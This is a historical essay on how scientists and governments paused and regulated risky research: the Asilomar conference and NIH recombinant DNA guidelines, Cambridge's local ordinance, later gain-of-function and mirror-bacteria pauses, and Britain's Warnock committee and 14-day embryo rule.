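The meeting took place on 24–27 February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove, California. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, with 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers limited attendance to people who did or planned recombinant DNA research and people with special knowledge of its hazards, which they said would allow the frankest analysis of the risks.

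The experts disagreed. A working group on plasmids had written a long and cautious classification of experiments. A group on animal viruses wrote two pages and thought existing precautions for moderate-risk tumour viruses would cover most cases. One of its members, the NIH virologist Andrew Lewis, dissented and wanted researchers to wait for safer vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry foreign DNA into a cell). Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause without categorical restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

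Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, led a session on what became known as biological containment. Air locks and filters keep a microbe in the laboratory, but they fail if somebody carries it out on their hands or in their gut. Brenner proposed using bacteria, plasmids and viruses that were too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Several participants stayed up that night and designed a safer form of lambda, a virus that infects bacteria.

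On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists about negligence suits and the agencies that might claim authority over their laboratories. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers worked through the night on a draft, which the participants debated for one morning. They agreed overwhelmingly that the pause was over and work should proceed with safeguards. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the statement as a whole, and Cohen protested that he couldn't support something without seeing the wording. The organisers revised the text afterwards, so the participants had endorsed its principles but not every detail of the published version.

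### Which barrier?

The final version, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, came out in June 1975. It is based on the principles that scientists should make containment an essential part of an experiment's design and that the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The organisers defined four levels of containment.

| Risk | When it applies | Main precautions |
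|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The experiment creates a novel organism, but the evidence suggests that the DNA will not make it appreciably more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | The organism could cause significant disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure below that outside the laboratory, weakened hosts and vectors |
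| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested hosts and vectors |

The 1975 Asilomar conference recommended that nobody yet attempt three kinds of experiment at any level of containment: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

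The organisers could not have said whether an experiment was dangerous. They wrote that biologists knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, less about whether foreign DNA helps or hinders them, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying segments of animal or plant DNA could infect higher organisms. The obvious way to find out was to make such bacteria and test them, which meant taking the risk before anyone had measured it. But a biologist could work out which barrier an experiment needed before starting it, by looking up where the DNA came from and what would carry it.

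Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, argues that containment made the pause workable. He compares the pause with the ban on using phones and other personal devices during take-off and landing. Manufacturers could test whether the signals disturbed an aircraft's electronics by running an empty plane through the same procedures on the ground, without exposing passengers to the hazard. Containment gave biologists a similar setting for experiments, and the results could later justify looser rules.

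Deciding how much containment an experiment needed still meant guessing how dangerous it was. The organisers admitted that early estimates would be "difficult and intuitive", and biologists who thought an experiment riskier than their colleagues did would want stronger containment. But they now disagreed about one level of containment more or less, whereas before they had disagreed about whether to do the experiment at all. The statement made compromise easier by calling for strict standards at the start and regular reassessment.

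The organisers based some of the rules on rough estimates of risk. They assigned DNA from birds and mammals to moderate-risk laboratories, because it was more likely than other DNA to contain hidden viruses that infect people. They thought DNA from cold-blooded animals was less risky, unless the animal made something dangerous such as a toxin. They worried least about bacteria that already swap genes in nature, because a laboratory was unlikely to make a combination that had not already occurred.

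### From a statement to a rulebook

The NIH advisory committee held its first meeting the day after Asilomar and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules. It then spent most of 1975 writing a fuller version. Most people who wrote in about an early draft thought it too lax, while others thought it too strict. At its December meeting the committee compared three drafts line by line and voted on each item. The committee conceded in NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) that without data the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon", but not known.

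Fredrickson, then the director of NIH, released the guidelines on 23 June 1976, before his staff had completed the environmental study that federal law required. He argued that dangerous organisms were more likely to escape if NIH did nothing. The rules were stricter than Asilomar's and expressed containment on two scales.

| Level | What it meant |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard practice on an open bench, with no special engineering |
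| P2 | Limited access during experiments, and safety cabinets for work that makes a considerable spray |
| P3 | A laboratory closed to the public, with air flowing inward and no open vessels on the bench |
| P4 | An isolated maximum-security facility with air locks, showers and sterilised waste |
| EK1 | An ordinary laboratory strain of E. coli called K-12, with a vector unlikely to spread |
| EK2 | A weakened strain or vector, or both, that has passed a survival test in the laboratory |
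| EK3 | An EK2 system whose weakness tests in animals and other relevant environments have confirmed |

The K-12 strain of *E. coli* came from a patient in the 1920s and had lived in laboratories ever since. It does not usually settle in a healthy bowel, even when people swallow large doses. Critics still objected to using any relative of a gut bacterium. NIH agreed to support the search for alternatives, but argued that K-12 was safer than a substitute that biologists knew much less about.

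For a system to qualify as EK2, its developers had to show that a marker gene on the vector would survive no more than one time in 100 million outside specially designed laboratory conditions. The committee based the standard on the gene's survival because a dying bacterium might pass its plasmid to a healthy one. Biologists could weaken a strain with mutations that made it need an unusual nutrient or left it vulnerable to bile salts.

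If a spill released 1,000 such bacteria, the gene would survive in about one spill in 100,000, assuming the outside world was as hostile as the test. Ten litres of dense culture, however, can hold roughly 10 trillion bacteria, of which about 100,000 would keep the gene alive at the same rate. The committee had not yet fixed the temperature or growth medium for measuring survival, and NIH declined to standardise the method so early.

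### One experiment through the table

A biologist looked up the right combination by the source of the foreign DNA. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists the entries, a selection of which follows.

| Source of the DNA copied in E. coli | Containment |
|---|---|
| Monkeys, apes and humans | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 with EK2 |
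| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with E. coli in nature | P1 with EK1 |
| Animal viruses | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |

A biologist who wanted to copy one chicken gene first checked NIH's list of forbidden experiments, which the agency had lengthened since Asilomar. The list ruled out DNA from dangerous pathogens, genes for potent toxins, some transfers of drug resistance and any deliberate release into the environment, but it allowed DNA from healthy chicken cells.

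She then chops up all the chicken's DNA and inserts the fragments at random, in what biologists call a "shotgun" experiment. She cannot know in advance which genes each bacterium will receive, so she needs P3 and EK2. If she first purifies the gene until it makes up 99 per cent of the DNA by weight, and has evidence that it includes nothing harmful, she may drop one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once she has isolated a colony of bacteria that carries the gene and characterised it rigorously, she can ask NIH for permission to work at P2 with EK1. Although she is copying the same gene each time, she needs less containment as she learns more about what else might be in the flask.

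The table's requirements could also prevent research that it did not forbid. By January 1977, NIH had certified only three EK2 systems and no EK3 system, so a shotgun experiment with adult human DNA required one of the few P4 facilities. Fredrickson worried that the EK2 strains were so weak, even in a laboratory, that some lines of research might fail.

### Enforcement by grant

NIH had no power to license laboratories, but it paid for a large share of American biomedical research, and those who broke its guidelines would lose their funding. The lead scientist on a project had to estimate the hazard and propose a containment level. The university had to appoint a biohazards committee, the forerunner of today's institutional biosafety committees, to certify the facilities and the staff's training, and the committee's minutes were open to the public. The scientists who reviewed the grant application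 for NIH then made their own estimate of the hazard, and sent disputes they could not resolve to the national advisory committee or to NIH staff. Scientists could raise the containment level on their own judgement, but needed approval to go below the guidelines.

Like the Atomic Energy Commission, NIH both promoted a field and policed it. Much of the scientific community urged Fredrickson not to turn the guidelines into federal regulations, because regulations are slow to change, while some public commentators wanted regulations. He kept them as guidelines for the time being and promised at least as much opportunity for public comment as formal rule-making would give. NIH could therefore easily tighten the rules if a danger appeared, or relax them under pressure from the scientists who had to follow them.

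The worst gap was in private industry, where a drug company that took no federal money could ignore the guidelines. NIH met industry representatives in June 1976, and Fredrickson wrote that he hoped everyone would adopt the guidelines voluntarily. Other federal agencies soon applied them to their own grant-holders, but the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that the guidelines were still not law and that agencies could enforce them only against researchers who received federal funds. NIH had considered asking for legislation that would cover everybody, but objected to the delay, the cost of new administrative machinery and the inflexibility of statutes.

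### What the organisers left out

David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opened the Asilomar conference by setting aside the use of the technique in weapons and its use to alter human genes. In July 1975, in reply to an enquiry from Baltimore, a lawyer at the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency confirmed that the Biological Weapons Convention forbade making recombinant DNA for weapons. Fredrickson told the public in 1976 that the research was not directed at altering human genes. NIH acknowledged that similar techniques might one day make such alteration possible, and left the subject for broad discussion in other forums.

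The organisers also left the question of who should decide off the agenda. On the third morning the participants received an open letter from a group called Science for the People. The signatories, some of them molecular biologists, wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, and did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely on their own. The conference never formally discussed the letter. That evening the lawyers also told the scientists that the public would insist on a role, but they spoke as invited advisers.

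Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, and the historian Benjamin Hurlbut are among the critics who think these omissions mattered more than the rules. Their main argument, as Guttinger summarises it, is that scientists tend to define risks narrowly when they define them without other people. The specialists at Asilomar treated risk as the escape of a harmful organism from a laboratory, a problem specialists can solve, so other people's worries seemed like matters for later. NIH relaxed the rules within a few years, but scientists went on treating Asilomar as the model of responsible conduct and kept its assumption that experts should identify the hazards before everyone else joins in.

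Berg replied in later essays that the organisers had deliberately left out the ethical questions because they had less than four days, the applications were speculative and far off, and the urgent question was whether the experiments might make people ill. Baltimore had warned the participants that if they failed to agree, there was nobody else to turn to. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, since they struggled to agree even on containment for frog DNA.

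The critics are right that keeping the 1975 debate narrow was a choice. Berg had discussed the social consequences of the new biology in 1970 with Leon Kass, who published a widely read article on them the next year. The choice also shaped later discussion. In February 1976 NIH invited public witnesses to a meeting and asked its advisers whether the guidelines struck the right balance between public responsibility and scientific freedom. The guidelines were already in draft, so the discussion started from how much containment to require. Most commentators favoured going ahead, which suggests that a wider debate in 1975 might have reached the same answer on laboratory work.

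Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant at the Asilomar conference, complained that it lacked "ecologists with a global point of view". The organisers wrote that molecular biologists generally did not study how organisms survive in nature and would need to work with people who did. This gap mattered little while engineered organisms were supposed to stay indoors, but laboratory containment levels could not help regulators decide whether to release a plant or microbe designed to live in a field. The draft guidelines would have allowed scientists to release an engineered organism after tests that left no reasonable doubt of its safety. Donald Fredrickson, the director of the National Institutes of Health, instead banned all deliberate release, and expected to change the rule when useful farm organisms were ready.

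## Recombinant DNA after 1976: was the hazard real?

On 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing about a laboratory that Harvard University wanted to build. The guidelines specified how much containment an experiment needed, but they did not cover what the councillors wanted to know, which was whether anybody should do such experiments in their city at all.

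Within six years NIH had withdrawn most of its restrictions, and nobody had reported an illness caused by a recombinant organism. Most biologists concluded that they had overestimated the hazard and had corrected themselves as evidence came in. In *Molecular Politics*, a history of genetic engineering policy in the United States and Britain, Wright argues instead that the science remained uncertain throughout, and that scientists and companies with a stake in the research shaped the conclusion.

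### Cambridge stops the work

The dispute began when the Harvard molecular biologist Mark Ptashne planned to convert two rooms into a P3 laboratory with $500,000 from NIH (Leber 2025, *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*). Ruth Hubbard, a Harvard biologist, and her husband George Wald, a Nobel laureate, objected. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, who had long quarrelled with Harvard over its tax privileges, read about the plan in a local newspaper and took up their cause. "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein," he said, according to *Time*'s *Doomsday*.

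After a second hearing in July, the council called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and both universities agreed. The city appointed a review board to study the problem in the meantime. Its members included a nurse, an engineer, a physician, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand, according to *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983), an account by an NIH official. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and cross-examined experts on both sides.

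In January 1977 the board recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. *One city's concern*, a newspaper article, reported that the board had decided neither the risks nor the advantages were properly known. Under the additions, the city would have its own biohazards committee, the universities' committees would include a representative of laboratory technicians, and staff would receive safety training. In February the council passed these rules as an ordinance, the first American legislation on recombinant DNA research. Wald and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who disagreed with him about the research, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them.

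The board's members had no better data than NIH, and they accepted nearly the same containment rules. Their ordinance mainly changed when the rules applied and who made the judgment. NIH could enforce its guidelines only against people who took federal money, whereas the ordinance applied to laboratories in Cambridge regardless of funding. The board also considered whether people living near the experiments were willing to accept them, a question the Asilomar organisers had left off their agenda.

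Historians have often presented Cambridge as a model of public participation. Leber thinks they have made too much of it, partly because a large oral-history collection at MIT made the episode easy to study. Some of the historians had also been participants, including Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the review board and wrote one of the main histories of the debate. Harvard finished the laboratory but never used it for P3 experiments, because NIH had already loosened its rules. When the biotechnology company Biogen opened in Cambridge in 1983, Vellucci said its research didn't worry him as long as it paid taxes.

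### Sixteen bills and no law

In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Gerald Ford to ensure that all researchers followed the NIH guidelines, whoever funded them. Ford set up a committee of federal agencies, which recommended a law covering private industry. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills, and more than 100 witnesses testified before four subcommittees. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes proposals ranging from a total moratorium, pending a risk assessment, to licences for researchers and laboratories. Two major bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, got through committee, but neither reached the floor.

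Members of Congress disagreed about the details, including whether a federal law should override stricter local ones. Scientists lobbied to keep oversight with NIH (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). To reach companies without a new law, Joseph Califano, the health secretary, told the FDA to announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines. Even drug companies that did not need NIH's money needed the FDA's approval to sell a drug.

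By about the end of 1977, some of the biologists who had called for the 1974 pause had also come to think their early fears exaggerated, and they opposed special legislation as costly and unnecessary. They could point to more than 250 investigations in the United States and abroad with no sign of harm to people or the environment.

That record was weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if one investigation in 84 caused noticeable harm, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in 250. Researchers had also done much of this work behind the barriers whose necessity was in dispute, so the clean record might have meant either that the organisms were harmless or that the barriers worked. Biologists needed evidence about what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

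### Could the laboratory bacterium start an epidemic?

In June 1977 scientists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most biologists used. Unlike the Asilomar conference, which had drawn mainly on molecular biologists, the participants included people who studied gut bacteria and infectious disease. They agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

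Their reasoning depended on how many things a germ must do to cause an epidemic. It has to survive the journey to a new host, settle there against competitors, damage the host and spread to other people. A recombinant bacterium usually carries at most one foreign gene among thousands of its own, and K-12 was already bad at the early steps. A toxin gene might make K-12 harmful to somebody who swallowed it, but would not help it settle in the gut or spread.

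Wright objects that this answered a narrower question than the public had asked. Peterson lists eleven hazards that scientists were discussing by 1973, and K-12's weakness bears on only some of them. A dying K-12 cell might still pass its plasmid to a hardier strain in the same gut. Bacteria that made an animal protein might provoke a damaging immune response. Somebody might create or strengthen a plant disease. Scientists held further meetings on viruses and plant diseases before NIH revised its guidelines, but the agreement about K-12 justified most of the later changes.

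### The mouse experiment

Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe, virologists at NIH, led a direct test of whether a gut bacterium might deliver a tumour virus, the fear that had stopped Paul Berg in 1971. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours in rodents. Mice catch it easily and then make antibodies to it, so the researchers could detect an infection from a blood sample.

The team spliced the virus's complete DNA into plasmids and into lambda, a virus that infects bacteria. They gave mice the recombinant material, including live bacteria of a weakened K-12 strain, by mouth or by injection. They worked in a maximum-security laboratory at Fort Detrick, a former biological weapons centre in Maryland, and published their results in *Science* in March 1979.

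Feeding mice the live bacteria did not infect them. Some injections did, notably those of lambda carrying two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end, but they were far less infectious than the ordinary virus. The second copy mattered because splicing a single copy into a vector breaks the virus's circular DNA at one point. Two copies in a row include one unbroken set of genes, from which a mouse cell can recover a working virus.

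NIH officials found the results reassuring because polyoma itself was much more dangerous to a mouse than a bacterium carrying polyoma's DNA, so a laboratory that could safely handle the virus could safely handle the recombinant. Critics replied that the injections had demonstrated a new, if inefficient, route of infection. Both points are fair. The experiment tested a known virus in one species, and it could not show what an unidentified stretch of animal DNA might do. That uncertainty was why NIH had demanded so much containment for shotgun experiments.

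At Asilomar, biologists worried that a bacterium carrying random animal DNA might make a harmful protein. In 1977 researchers found that many genes in animals and other complex organisms contain intervening sequences, which the cell cuts out before it makes the protein. Bacteria cannot do this, so a random animal gene will seldom work properly in them.

The same discovery did not prevent scientists from deliberately making a gene work. By 1979 researchers had published methods for getting bacteria to make the hormone somatostatin, human insulin and human growth hormone. They had good evidence that accidents were unlikely to create a dangerous bacterium, but that evidence did not cover what people might build deliberately.

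Some of this evidence could have come sooner. Fredrickson concedes in his memoir that the Asilomar restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". Under a strict containment rule, the experiments most likely to reveal a hazard or rule one out must be done in the scarcest laboratories.

### How NIH relaxed the rules

The 1976 guidelines included no procedure for changing them. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, writes in the memoir's foreword that proposals to revise them could therefore look like violations. NIH published a draft revision in 1977 and a second in July 1978, which filled 136 pages of the *Federal Register*. Officials sent the second draft to more than 2,500 people and received 170 responses before issuing the final version in December.

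The committee began as 14 scientists and added a professor of government and a bioethicist in 1976. Under the 1978 revision it had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes, the environment or occupational health. Each university's biosafety committee had to include at least two people from outside the university to represent the surrounding community. Anybody could propose a change. NIH would publish the proposal at least 30 days before a meeting, the committee would debate it in public and vote, and the director would decide and publish the decision.

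With this procedure in place, NIH changed the guidelines about every three months.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment in general; the experiments thought least hazardous exempt; wider committees |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many K-12 experiments; many researchers need notify only their local committee; companies may register voluntarily |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for more kinds of host; less notification |
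| July 1981 | Experiments with K-12 and a few other hosts exempt |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding; advance review of certain experiments |

The July 1981 change mattered most because it exempted studies that used K-12. Johnson reports that these were about 80 per cent of studies, so most recombinant DNA research was no longer subject to the rules.

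In April 1981 the committee discussed a proposal by Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group rejected the idea, and its chairman, Susan Gottesman, proposed keeping the guidelines mandatory. The committee voted for her version by 17 to 3 in February 1982. Walters estimates that the whole regulatory effort delayed research by two or three years at most.

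No federal law required private companies to follow the guidelines. In 1980 NIH formally invited them to register their biosafety committees, have new hosts and vectors certified and submit experiments for review, with protection for trade secrets. Growing more than ten litres needed the NIH director's approval, which the developers of bacterial insulin, growth hormone and interferon requested and received. Fifty-one companies had registered their committees by 1983.

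Johnson writes that most companies complied, but nobody could count those that did not. A 1980 Senate bill, S. 2234, would have required private laboratories to report their work to the government, but Congress did not act on it. Self-governance worked because companies had reasons to cooperate. They needed the FDA's approval for their drugs, and several towns and states had made the guidelines law.

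### From bacteria to patients

As concern about laboratory hazards declined, the committee took up a question its founders had put aside, the use of recombinant DNA in patients. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without authorisation to try to treat two patients with the blood disease thalassaemia, one in Israel and one in Italy. Fredrickson appointed a group of NIH employees to investigate, and they found that Cline had broken both the DNA guidelines and the federal rules that protect human subjects. NIH penalised him through his grants.

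In 1982 a presidential commission on bioethics suggested, as one option, adapting the committee to oversee human gene transfer. The committee agreed to review proposals case by case, and a working group under Walters wrote the "Points to Consider", a set of questions for researchers. NIH scientists carried out the first authorised gene-transfer experiment in 1990.

By then the FDA was reviewing the same trials as it would those of any other drug. Gene therapy fitted that category well, since the FDA already asked whether experimental treatments would hurt or help patients. In 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee. Scientific societies and other groups protested, and NIH (1996) published a revised plan that November. The committee survived but lost its power to approve individual trials. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's remaining role in reviewing trials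 and reassigned it to emerging biotechnologies in general.

The argument for keeping the committee had been that it met in public, while the FDA reviewed applications in private. The death of Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy volunteer, in a University of Pennsylvania trial in 1999 strengthened that argument, because it raised questions about researchers' financial interests as well as the treatment's safety. Two agencies might ask applicants for much the same evidence but differ in how much of it outsiders could see.

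NIH has kept adding to what remains of the 1976 rules. It later extended them to synthetic nucleic acids, since by then biologists could order DNA from a chemical supplier without cutting it out of an organism. In 2024 it set minimum containment for gene-drive organisms, whose altered genes spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows.

In 2025 NIH began a wider overhaul of its biosafety policies and invited public comment on how to modernise them. The main difficulty is deciding which experiments the guidelines should cover. They apply to experiments that splice DNA, because splicing was new and worrying when NIH wrote them, but a natural pathogen can be far more dangerous than K-12 with a frog's gene in it. If officials based the rules on how dangerous an organism is, they could judge both by the same standard, but they would lose a test that anybody can apply before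 starting work, which is whether the experiment involves splicing.

### Evidence or interests?

Wright's best evidence that the facts alone did not determine policy is a comparison with Britain. British officials had the same scientific evidence as the Americans, but their Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group included trade union representatives who spoke for laboratory workers. As a result, British policy differed from American policy from 1976 to 1978. Pressure to deregulate and fear of foreign competition then overcame the unions' reservations, and the two countries' rules converged.

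Some of the dates favour Wright too. NIH first relaxed its rules substantially in December 1978, before it published the polyoma results in March 1979 and settled its programme for assessing recombinant DNA risks that September. Money was also coming into the field. Companies were preparing to sell bacterial insulin, and in June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that inventors could patent living things made by genetic engineering.

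Research interests alone probably don't explain why the guidelines were relaxed. The Falmouth workshop on the risks of E. coli K-12 took place 18 months before the first relaxation, and the largest changes concerned K-12, the strain biologists knew best. The committee also rejected the voluntary code that Baltimore and Campbell proposed, which it would probably have accepted if research interests had simply controlled it.

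The timing cannot distinguish the two explanations any further, because the same experiments made the technique look both profitable and safe. Historians on both sides were also involved in the dispute. Talbot and Fredrickson helped run the NIH system, and Leber notes that Wright was active in Science for the People, the group that had demanded a longer moratorium at Asilomar.

The later record strongly supports the biologists' view that ordinary laboratory work with recombinant DNA posed little hazard. By 1983, Talbot could point to millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories with no demonstrated harm. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, judge that the fears about "Frankenstein-type microbes" were greatly overstated. Fredrickson, however, thought it unfair to judge the choices made in 1975 by the absence of accidents,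 which nobody could have known about then. The people who relaxed the rules in 1978 should also be judged by what they knew at the time. Their conclusion about K-12 was right, and they had reasonable grounds for it, but they had not tested every hazard on the list.

Wright's argument is more persuasive about which hazards officials studied. NIH supported experiments on whether recombinant bacteria could infect animals. No comparable programme examined what would follow if private companies owned the technique, or who should decide about altering human genes. Animal experiments could not answer those questions, and most of the people who chose the experiments were biologists.

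### Two later pauses

In October 2014 the American government paused funding for certain "gain-of-function" research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause covered work that officials reasonably expected to make these viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It was imposed by the government rather than by scientists. The viruses were already known to kill people, so the safety record of the K-12 strain of E. coli was no guide to their risk.

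Officials commissioned a study of risks and benefits and consulted a biosecurity advisory board. They lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them, although they had not settled how likely a laboratory was to start a pandemic. As in 1975, scientists could resume work because there was an agreed procedure, but this time reviewers had to weigh the expected benefits as well as the precautions.

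President Donald Trump started a new pause with an executive order in May 2025. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended other federally funded work of that kind until officials had written a new policy. They had 120 days and missed the September deadline. Meanwhile, universities and funding agencies had to decide which existing projects fitted the definition. The 1974 request was easier to follow, though nobody could enforce it, because its signatories had named two types of experiment.

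The 2025 order also called for a strategy to govern research that receives no federal money. NIH had faced the same gap in 1976 and had filled it only with voluntary registration and help from the FDA. Drug companies had a reason to cooperate because they would eventually need a regulator's approval, but a private laboratory that does not intend to sell anything has no such reason.

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror cells, warned in *Science* that such an organism might escape the defences that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They asked that nobody try to make mirror bacteria, or fund the attempt, unless compelling evidence showed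 that the organisms would not pose extraordinary dangers.

The 1974 signatories had accepted better containment as grounds for ending their pause. The mirror-life group did not, because even a well-designed barrier might fail through accident or deliberate misuse. The group also acted much earlier in the technology's development, when it thought mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away, whereas biologists were already splicing DNA when Berg's group wrote its letter. Because no company depended on mirror bacteria and no laboratory had made one, the 2024 group could ask for a broad restriction with little immediate disruption. It left researchers free to study individual mirror molecules, some of which may make useful drugs.

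## Embryo research in Britain: how long may an embryo be kept?

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham, England, in July 1978. Doctors had fertilised her mother's egg in a laboratory dish and moved the embryo to the womb. Clinics soon began fertilising several eggs at a time to improve the chances of pregnancy, which left them with spare embryos to freeze, discard or study.

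Biologists had answered many of the fears about recombinant DNA by testing whether the bacteria could infect animals. Embryo research raised no fear of escape, but people disagreed about whether it was right to experiment on an embryo at all. Weinberg had argued that such conflicts of value belong to politics.

An embryo in a dish fitted neither of the obvious legal categories, person and property. English law treats a child as a person only from birth, and the abortion statutes protected a fetus inside a woman's body. Treating the embryo as a person would have made it hard for a clinic to discard it, while treating it as property would have let its owners sell it. The lawyer James Lawford Davies still describes the embryo as neither in *What is the embryo's special status in law?*, from the Progress Educational Trust (PET), a British fertility and genetics charity.

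### A philosopher in the chair

In July 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend policies and safeguards. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, a social worker, a theologian and the developmental biologist Anne McLaren. Scientists had judged their own field at Asilomar, but Warnock thought that opponents of embryo research would never have trusted a committee led by a scientist or doctor, as she explained in BioNews' *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14-day rule*.

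Nearly 300 organisations and individuals in the field and 695 members of the public sent evidence. Hammond-Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, examined 97 submissions on embryo research from organisations. She counted 36 against it, 33 in favour and 28 that were unclear or took no side. Catholic bishops argued that a new human being exists from conception. The Royal College of General Practitioners objected that an embryo cannot consent. Medical schools and health boards pointed to infertility and inherited disease.

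The committee asked "how it is right to treat the human embryo" rather than trying to say when life begins, because its members were as divided as their witnesses. They wrote that the question of when life begins sounds factual but mixes facts with moral judgements.

All of them agreed that the embryo should have some protection in law. The majority thought that this protection could give way to the benefits of research, within limits. Their report, published in July 1984, recommended that:

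- nobody should handle a human embryo outside the body without a licence from a new statutory authority;
- nobody should keep one alive for more than 14 days after fertilisation;
- nobody should transfer an embryo to a woman after experimenting on it.

Three members dissented and opposed all embryo research, because they thought it wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it. Four others would have allowed research on spare embryos but not the creation of embryos for research. Among the submissions that Hammond-Browning read, only one, from the Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis, clearly set out the majority's implicit view that an embryo's value grows as it develops.

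### Why 14 days?

The committee needed a point at which protection would become absolute. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) reports that the committee considered the fifth day, when an embryo begins to implant in the womb, and the eleventh, when it finishes. McLaren proposed day 14, just before the normal appearance of the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body's axis will form. Until the streak appears, an embryo can still split into twins and two embryos can merge into one, so nobody can say that a particular individual exists. McLaren said that if she had to choose a stage at which "I began being me", it would be this one.

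Biology suggested a limit of around two weeks but did not require a fixed number of days. Embryos develop at different speeds, so a rule based only on the primitive streak would have allowed some to be kept longer than others. Warnock was sure that a rule based on a stage of development would have failed. "Everybody can count up to 14, and everybody can keep a record," she told BioNews. An inspector could check a date in a logbook without having to agree with a scientist about what was visible under a microscope.

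The philosopher John Harris objected that the primitive streak was irrelevant. If an embryo matters because it could become a person, it already has that potential on day 13, and the streak only shows how many people it could become. Opponents of research agreed, and concluded that the law should protect embryos from fertilisation onwards. Harris rejected that conclusion because he did not think potential persons had the claims of actual ones. Both sides also complained that nobody could say how to treat an embryo without first saying what it was.

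That is a fair criticism of the committee's philosophy, but less so of its policy. The members could not have agreed on the embryo's moral status. Hammond-Browning adds that a definite answer on moral status might have undermined the Abortion Act of 1967, because full protection from conception would have left little room for legal abortion. The committee instead asked what people should be allowed to do with embryos, a question that could be put to a vote even among people who disagreed about moral status.

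### From voluntary licences to a criminal law

Parliament was at first hostile to embryo research. Most speakers in the Lords and Commons debates of late 1984 opposed it, according to *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (PGD, or preimplantation genetic diagnosis, is testing an embryo for inherited disease before transferring it to the womb). In February 1985, MPs voted by 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban experiments on IVF embryos. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the time available for debate.

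The alarmed researchers set up their own regulator. The Medical Research Council, which funds British biomedical science, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority in 1985, with lay members as well as doctors and scientists. It adopted the 14-day limit, visited clinics and approved research projects, but it could not punish anyone who ignored it. In 1989 it renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority, as a reminder that ministers had yet to legislate.

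Self-governance gave researchers a working system to point to while they campaigned. Early speeches in favour of research concentrated on infertility, but later ones often centred on preventing genetic disease. Supporters began to use the word "pre-embryo" for the first 14 days, which opponents saw as a way of avoiding the problem by renaming the embryo. In April 1990, a team at Hammersmith Hospital in London reported the first pregnancies after PGD. Shortly afterwards, in the decisive vote, MPs voted by 364 to 193 to let research continue.

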